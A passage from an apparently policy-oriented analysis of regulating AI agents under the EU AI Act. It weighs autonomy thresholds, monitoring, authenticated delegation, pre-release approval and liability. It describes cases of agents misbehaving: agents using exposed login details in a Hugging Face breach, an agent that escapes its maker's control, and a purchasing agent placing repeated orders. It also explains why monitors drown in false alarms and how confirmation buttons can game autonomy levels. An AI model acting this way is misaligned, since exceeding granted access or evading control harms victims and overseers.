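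An autonomy threshold would matter most for the fine-tuned model, which could become much more independent after very little extra training. The one-third rule is only in the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission could add a test of what the modified model can do. For example, a modifier might run both versions on 100 day-long tasks and notify the AI Office if the new version completed twice as many. If each attempt cost €20, the test would cost €4,000, which many firms could afford, although they might have to repeat it because results vary between runs.

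Classifying whole agents by autonomy would be harder. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank proposal, describes five levels, from agents that do narrow tasks under close supervision to agents that decide and act almost alone. Osmond and Jego reject such scales. In their view, a model becomes an agent once it can use tools in a repeating loop, so a rule that began at level four would exempt simpler agents that can already do harm. A provider could also lower its product's level by adding a confirmation button that users press without reading. Measured ability therefore seems a better basis for a threshold than the amount of supervision a provider promises.

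Continuous monitoring could detect the recruitment agent's growing preference for two universities. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to see how agents behave in use, instead of relying mainly on occasional reports. But Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* warns that monitoring may not work well for agents whose decisions people can't interpret and that act at great speed and scale. Suppose a provider's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. If a monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Monitoring would work better if it covered only a short list of serious actions, such as large payments and deletions. This would also limit how much personal data the provider had to collect.

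Agent identifiers would have helped the bakery if they also showed what the agent was allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a system that lets outsiders confirm who authorised an agent and under what conditions. If the purchasing agent's credential had included a daily spending limit, the wholesaler's agent could have checked it and refused the repeated orders. Both companies would need to use the same format, which could be costly for small software firms. Identifiers would have helped less at Hugging Face, where the agents used exposed login details and had no reason to identify themselves.

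Approval before release would give the recruitment agent an independent check it doesn't have now. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to such systems, but the Commission must consider whether there are enough qualified assessors. Approving frontier models would be a much larger task. If one approval took five people 40 working days, the AI Office's 36 evaluators could complete about 40 a year, assuming each worked 220 days and did nothing else. Fifteen labs that each submitted one major update a quarter would need 60 approvals a year. Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, so legislators would have to require permission for dangerous tests as well.

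Stricter liability would mainly change who pays after an accident, though it would also give companies a reason to prevent one. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to address gaps in the Act. Interface takes British law on self-driving vehicles as its model. Responsibility would move from users to developers as users lost control, and insurers would compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The homeowner whose garage burned could then receive €30,000 without first proving which agent was at fault. The bakery would benefit only if the new rules also covered companies' financial losses.

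The average cost might be modest. If one agent in 10,000 caused €30,000 of damage each year, the average would be €3 per agent a year. Insurers would worry more about a faulty model update that made thousands of agents fail at once, and might charge small providers high premiums for that risk.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI calls for "targeted refinements" to liability law rather than an entirely new approach. The revised Product Liability Directive makes one such refinement by easing the rules of proof, but courts have yet to apply those rules to agents. It is also unclear how courts would treat an agent that escapes. Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels researcher who questioned the AI Office's powers before release, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. A court would then have to decide whether that is enough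 or whether to also examine what the company did to contain the agent.
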